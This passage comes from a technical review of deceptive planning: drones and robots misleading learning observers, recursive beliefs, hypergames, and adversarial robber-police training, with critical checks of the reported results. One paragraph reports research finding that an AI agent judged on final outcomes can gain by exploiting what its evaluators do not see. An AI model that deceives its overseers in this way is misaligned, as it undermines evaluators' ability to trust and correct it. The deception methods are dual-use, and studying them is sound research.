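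If the drone turns left on every warehouse flight from now on, the attackers' estimate of the left-turn rate on warehouse flights is $(2+n)/(10+n)$ after $n$ such flights. After ten it is 60%, and a left turn makes them only 60% sure of the hospital. After 70 it is 90%, the same as for hospital flights, so a left turn doesn't change their belief and the detour is wasted. After 100, turning right deceives them better. They see right turns on 10% of hospital flights but expect them on only 7% of warehouse flights, so a right turn, the honest route to the warehouse, makes them 58% sure of the hospital.

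Cao and colleagues study this problem on larger maps. Their observer is a neural network first trained to recognise goals from honest shortest paths. On each journey, the network receives the first 40% to 60% of the agent's path and assigns a probability to each of five possible goals. It then receives the true goal and the rest of the path, and updates its weights. The agent receives only the probabilities the observer assigned.

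The agent could add these probabilities to its reward and update its policy after every journey, which Cao and colleagues call the naive approach. The policy then lags behind the observer, because the agent improves it against the observer it has just faced, and by the next journey that observer has learned from the agent's last path. They argue that this lag accumulates.

Their own method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), also updates the policy after every journey. If the observer assigns probability $P(G^\star)$ to the true goal, the agent minimises

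$$L=-\mathbb E\big[R_{\text{travel}}+(1-P(G^\star))\,r\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

Here $R_{\text{travel}}$ is the ordinary reward for the journey, $r$ is the reward attached to the true goal, and the last term is a penalty that is zero when all five goals seem equally likely. The penalty therefore also discourages the agent from making the observer certain of a false goal. Reaching the true goal gives a reward of 100, and each straight step subtracts 1. If $r$ is also 100, lowering the observer's belief in the true goal from 0.8 to 0.2 offsets 60 straight steps.

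DeMP adds a second, slower update. After every two journeys, it changes the policy parameters from which the next pair of journeys will start, so that the quick updates lead to a better result. Let $\theta_0$ be these starting parameters, $\theta_1$ the agent's parameters after one quick update, and $\phi_1$ the observer's weights after it has learned from the same journey. The effect of the starting point on the later loss is then

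$$\frac{dL}{d\theta_0}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_1}\frac{\partial\theta_1}{\partial\theta_0}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi_1}\frac{\partial\phi_1}{\partial\theta_0}.$$

The first term measures how well the agent will adapt. The second measures how the agent's current path will change the observer. Cao and colleagues prove that following the second term lets the agent anticipate the observer's learning.

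This proof probably doesn't explain their experimental results. To compute the second term, the agent would need to know how the observer's weights respond to a path, but it sees only the observer's predictions. Cao and colleagues also say they dropped second-order derivatives to save computation, and the anticipation term depends on one.

They ran 400 journeys in a row on maps of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They compared DeMP with the naive agent, an honest agent, Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model and Lewis and Miller's DEAM. The ambiguity model did fairly well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive paths. As the observer learned, it became better at recognising the goals of all four. DeMP kept the probability of the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer.

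Cao and colleagues also used a measure introduced by Masters and Sardina, the number of steps after the "last deceptive point". This point is the last place on the path where the observer does not yet rate the true goal above all the others. By this measure, too, DeMP misled the observer for more of the journey. When they updated the starting parameters after every journey instead of every second one, DeMP did about as well as the naive agent. Very long intervals between updates also made DeMP slightly worse.

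The results were less favourable to DeMP in a pursuit test with pirates, similar to Lewis and Miller's. Cao and colleagues took agents and observers after 50, 200 and 400 journeys and ran 100 trials with each. The pirates caught DeMP least often, but they caught every agent, including DeMP, more often as the observer gained experience, so the method slowed the observer's progress without stopping it.

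Cao and colleagues present these outcomes in graphs, without exact averages. DeMP's advantage over the honest agent, the ambiguity model and DEAM is unsurprising, because none of those three adapts to the observer between journeys. The naive agent is a more useful comparison. However, DeMP's paths also became much more varied than the naive agent's, and variety alone might slow a learning observer. Comparing DeMP with an agent that chose randomly among several decoy routes would have helped test this. The observer was also limited, because it made only one small adjustment after each journey, based on the latest path.

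It is also unclear whether the true goal changed between journeys, because the paper's appendix supports both readings. If the goal stayed the same for 400 journeys, an observer could have ignored the path and guessed the previous destination.

### Beliefs about beliefs

So far the agent could see its own surroundings, and only the observer lacked information. When each party has seen something that the other has not, the drone no longer knows what the attackers believe, because it does not know which of its turns they saw. It therefore needs a belief about their belief. The attackers likewise need a belief about what the drone has noticed about them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* describes these beliefs as distributions over distributions.

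The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly even if the parties use only the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The attackers then have five possible beliefs about whether the drone is going to the hospital. The drone has 70 possible beliefs about which of those five the attackers hold, and the attackers must in turn form a belief about which of those 70 the drone holds.

| Belief | Possible beliefs |
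|---|---|
| Attackers, about the destination | 5 |
| Drone, about the attackers' belief | 70 |
| Attackers, about the drone's belief about theirs | 1,088,430 |
| Drone, about that | about $6\times 10^{22}$ |

Such beliefs can affect what a deceiver should do. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives an example from a game in which players on red and blue teams hide which side they are on. A red player considers a move that makes sense for red only because an enemy general is in view. The move gives red away if blue knows that red can see the general, but it may be safe if blue is unaware of the general. Red therefore has to consider what blue thinks red knows.

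The same work stops at the second level because earlier research found that agents who reason one or two levels deep beat shallower opponents, while further levels add little. It also assumes that the other players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that everyone knows how each role plays, though it partly relaxes the second assumption. Stopping early makes the problem manageable but leaves the agent open to an opponent who reasons one level deeper. *ℵ-IPOMDP* addresses this weakness by letting the shallower agent look for anomalies in its opponent's behaviour, so it can detect that something is wrong even though it cannot model the deceiver.

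The one-sided stochastic games from cybersecurity avoid this growth by restricting who has private information. If the drone knew every sighting the attackers had made, it could compute their belief exactly, and only the first row of the table would remain. This restriction is realistic for a defender who has tapped an intruder's connection, but much less realistic for a drone that cannot tell who is watching.

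Another remedy is to assume that the target has limited memory. If each sighting is either "left" or "right", there are over a million possible sequences of 20 sightings, but only eight possible sequences for a target that remembers just the last three. Ahmadi and colleagues and Rahmani and colleagues both take this approach. The deceiver's plan then depends on how accurately it guesses what the target remembers.

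Partial observability also matters when people evaluate an AI agent's work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Lang and colleagues (2024) in explaining that an agent judged mainly on final outcomes can gain by exploiting what its evaluators do not see.

### When the parties disagree about the game

In all these models, the parties may be uncertain about the state, but they agree on which actions exist and what each outcome is worth. Hypergames drop this assumption. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a collection of "perceptual games", one for each party, which may differ in their players, actions or preferences.

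For example, a drone can cross a river by the north or the south bridge, and attackers can wait at one of them. The drone gains 10 if it avoids the attackers and nothing if it meets them. The attackers want to minimize the drone's payoff. The drone's operator has planted a false weather report, which leads the attackers to think that strong winds make the south bridge a bad choice for the drone. The first table gives the drone's true payoffs, and the second gives the payoffs as the attackers see them.

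| The drone's view (correct) | Attackers wait north | Attackers wait south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone goes north | 0 | 10 |
| Drone goes south | 10 | 0 |

| The attackers' view | Attackers wait north | Attackers wait south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone goes north | 0 | 10 |
| Drone goes south | −2 | −5 |

In the attackers' view, the drone does better by going north whatever they do, so they wait at the north bridge. What the drone earns depends on who knows about the disagreement:

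- In a first-level hypergame, neither party realises that the other sees a different game. The drone tosses a coin, which is the best it can do in its own game, and earns 5 on average. This is as much as it would have earned without the false report.
- In a second-level hypergame, at least one party knows that the views may differ. If the drone knows that the attackers believe the report, it goes south and earns 10. Hypergame theorists call the attackers' experience "strategic surprise".
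- In a third-level hypergame, a party also considers what another thinks about somebody's view. If the attackers know that the drone is counting on the report, they wait at the south bridge and the drone earns nothing.

Deceivers therefore gain nothing from a target's false belief if they don't know about it, and may end up worse off if they are wrong about it.

Hypergames also lack the guarantee that an equilibrium exists. An ordinary game with finitely many players and actions always has one if the players may randomise. Trencsenyi and colleagues define an equilibrium of a first-level hypergame as a set of strategies that is an equilibrium in every party's own game. The bridge example has none, because the only equilibrium in the drone's game is for both parties to toss a coin, while in the attackers' game both go north.

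Another version, the hypergame normal form, models the game from one player's side and lets that player hedge. The player gives weight $1-g$ to the payoff it expects and $g$ to the worst case, where $g$ is its "fear of being outguessed". Suppose the drone is 90% sure that the attackers are waiting in the north. Going south has an expected payoff of 9 and a worst case of 0, so it scores $9(1-g)$. Tossing a coin scores 5 whatever the value of $g$, so the drone should go south if $g$ is below 4/9 (about 0.44).

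If the attackers only doubted the weather report, one could model their doubt as a probability that the report was false and use an ordinary game with private information, like Pan and colleagues'. A hypergame can also represent possibilities that a player has never thought of. Trencsenyi and colleagues give an example in which one player of rock-paper-scissors does not know that scissors exists. They compare this to a well-known hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940.

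They also examined how researchers use hypergames. Their search, updated in April 2026, found 380 works, of which 49 used hypergames in a way that could guide an agent's decisions. Of these 49, 33 covered repeated interactions and nearly half were theoretical. Only 11 used the hypergame normal form, all in cybersecurity, the most active field. Of the 15 that came closest to practical use, nine relied on simplified versions of the theory.

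Trencsenyi and colleagues found no general-purpose language or simulation platform in which agents could reason about hypergames. The field is also small, with one group of co-authors responsible for about a quarter of the works. These counts show what researchers choose to build, but not whether an agent with a hypergame model outperforms one without it. The bridge example shows that any advantage would depend heavily on identifying the right level.

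### Targets that learn to resist

In Suttle and colleagues' work, the observer watches the agent and can also place an obstacle in its path. Mareddy and Maity (2025) go further in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings* and train the deceiver and the target against each other.

In Mareddy and Maity's game, a robber crosses a 7 × 7 grid to one of several exits. At each step, the police send one unit to an exit without knowing which one he has chosen, and the robber wants as few units as possible at his exit when he arrives. Rostobaya and colleagues solve a similar path-planning game, but only for two goals. Mareddy and Maity add more exits and obstacles, and let each side learn with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values.

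Mareddy and Maity designed each network's reward specifically for this game. The robber gets a large bonus at his exit, minus penalties for the time he takes and for units the police have recently sent there. The police are rewarded for sending the unit to the exit the robber has just moved towards, because a reward for guarding the right exit would tell them which one it is. If he has moved closer to several exits, the reward favours the one where his remaining distance plus the number of units already there is smallest. Much of the police's skill at inference therefore comes from the way the reward was designed.

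Mareddy and Maity measure deception by the percentage of units that the police send to false exits. With two exits and no obstacles, the game has an exact game-theoretic solution, so they could compare the learned police with police who followed that solution. In their figures, the game-theoretic police wasted fewer units against all five kinds of robber tested. Against the learned robber, for example, they wasted 26% of their units, while the learned police wasted 28.57%. This contradicts the paper's statement that the learned police consistently did better.

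The table gives the percentage of units that the learned police wasted in each environment. The second robber visits one false exit before going to his own.

| Environment | Robber takes shortest path | Robber visits a false exit first | Learned robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 28.57 | 34.00 | 28.57 |
| Two exits, obstacles | 32.00 | 36.00 | 28.57 |
| Several exits | 57.14 | 66.00 | 44.44 |
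| Several exits, obstacles | 57.14 | 80.50 | 78.23 |
| Exits change position | 53.12 | 64.00 | 40.34 |
| Exits change position, obstacles | 52.76 | 60.22 | 72.25 |

The learned robber misled the learned police more than an honest robber did in only two of the six environments, both with obstacles. In three of the others, he misled them less. This may mean that the police had learned to resist the particular robber they trained with. Mareddy and Maity also cite a score of 63.64% for the learned robber against police who chose exits at random, but those police ignore what he does, so he can't deceive them. With two exits, they should waste about half their units whatever his route, so the higher figure is probably chance. Each result is an average of only ten runs.

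The percentage can also mislead, because the robber cares about the number of units at his exit. If he takes seven steps and the police waste two units, he faces five. If he takes 14 steps and they waste half their units, he faces seven, so he is worse off despite the higher percentage. Mareddy and Maity note that a robber who exaggerates for too long harms himself, but their main measure does not account for this.

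Their strongest evidence is that removing the designed rewards raised the share of wasted units in the two-exit environment from 28.6% to 46.6%. When both sides trained on a single fixed layout, the share rose to 53.6%, no better than chance. Training took about 0.45 seconds per episode on an ordinary graphics card, or seven and a half minutes for 1,000 episodes.

Mareddy and Maity conclude that the two sides settle into behaviour resembling an equilibrium. To support this, they would need to freeze the trained police and train a new robber to exploit them, then repeat this with the roles reversed, because two networks can reach stable behaviour against each other and still lose badly to a new opponent.

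### What remains of the 2020 criticism

Zhang and Zhu's complaint that researchers computed deception on an underlying MDP concerned targets that see only part of their state. Researchers have largely answered it for attacks on the observations of a trained agent. Rahmani and colleagues' robot knows its position only from the colours of beacons, and Russo and Proutiere treat a victim under attack as an agent in a POMDP. But partial observation makes the computation harder. Finding the best set of false colours is NP-hard, and so is finding even a nearly optimal defence against false observations.

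Work on corrupted training has changed less. Aguilar Escamilla et al. and Lu et al. still study learners that see their state, and their proofs depend on this assumption. The complaint therefore still applies to this work, although Xu et al.'s attacks on deep-learning agents show that an adversary no longer always needs to know the environment.

Zhang and Zhu also pointed out that a POMDP describes conflict poorly because it has only one decision-maker. Pan et al. and Rostobaya et al. have since solved games with two decision-makers exactly, but only short games or games with two goals. Cao et al. and Mareddy and Maity use learning to handle larger problems, but without a guarantee that a cleverer opponent couldn't exploit the result.

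Exact methods still cannot solve conflicts in which both parties have private information, except in very small cases. Zhang and Zhu's model does not cover these conflicts either, because its agent has no opponent, only an environment that someone has made noisier.
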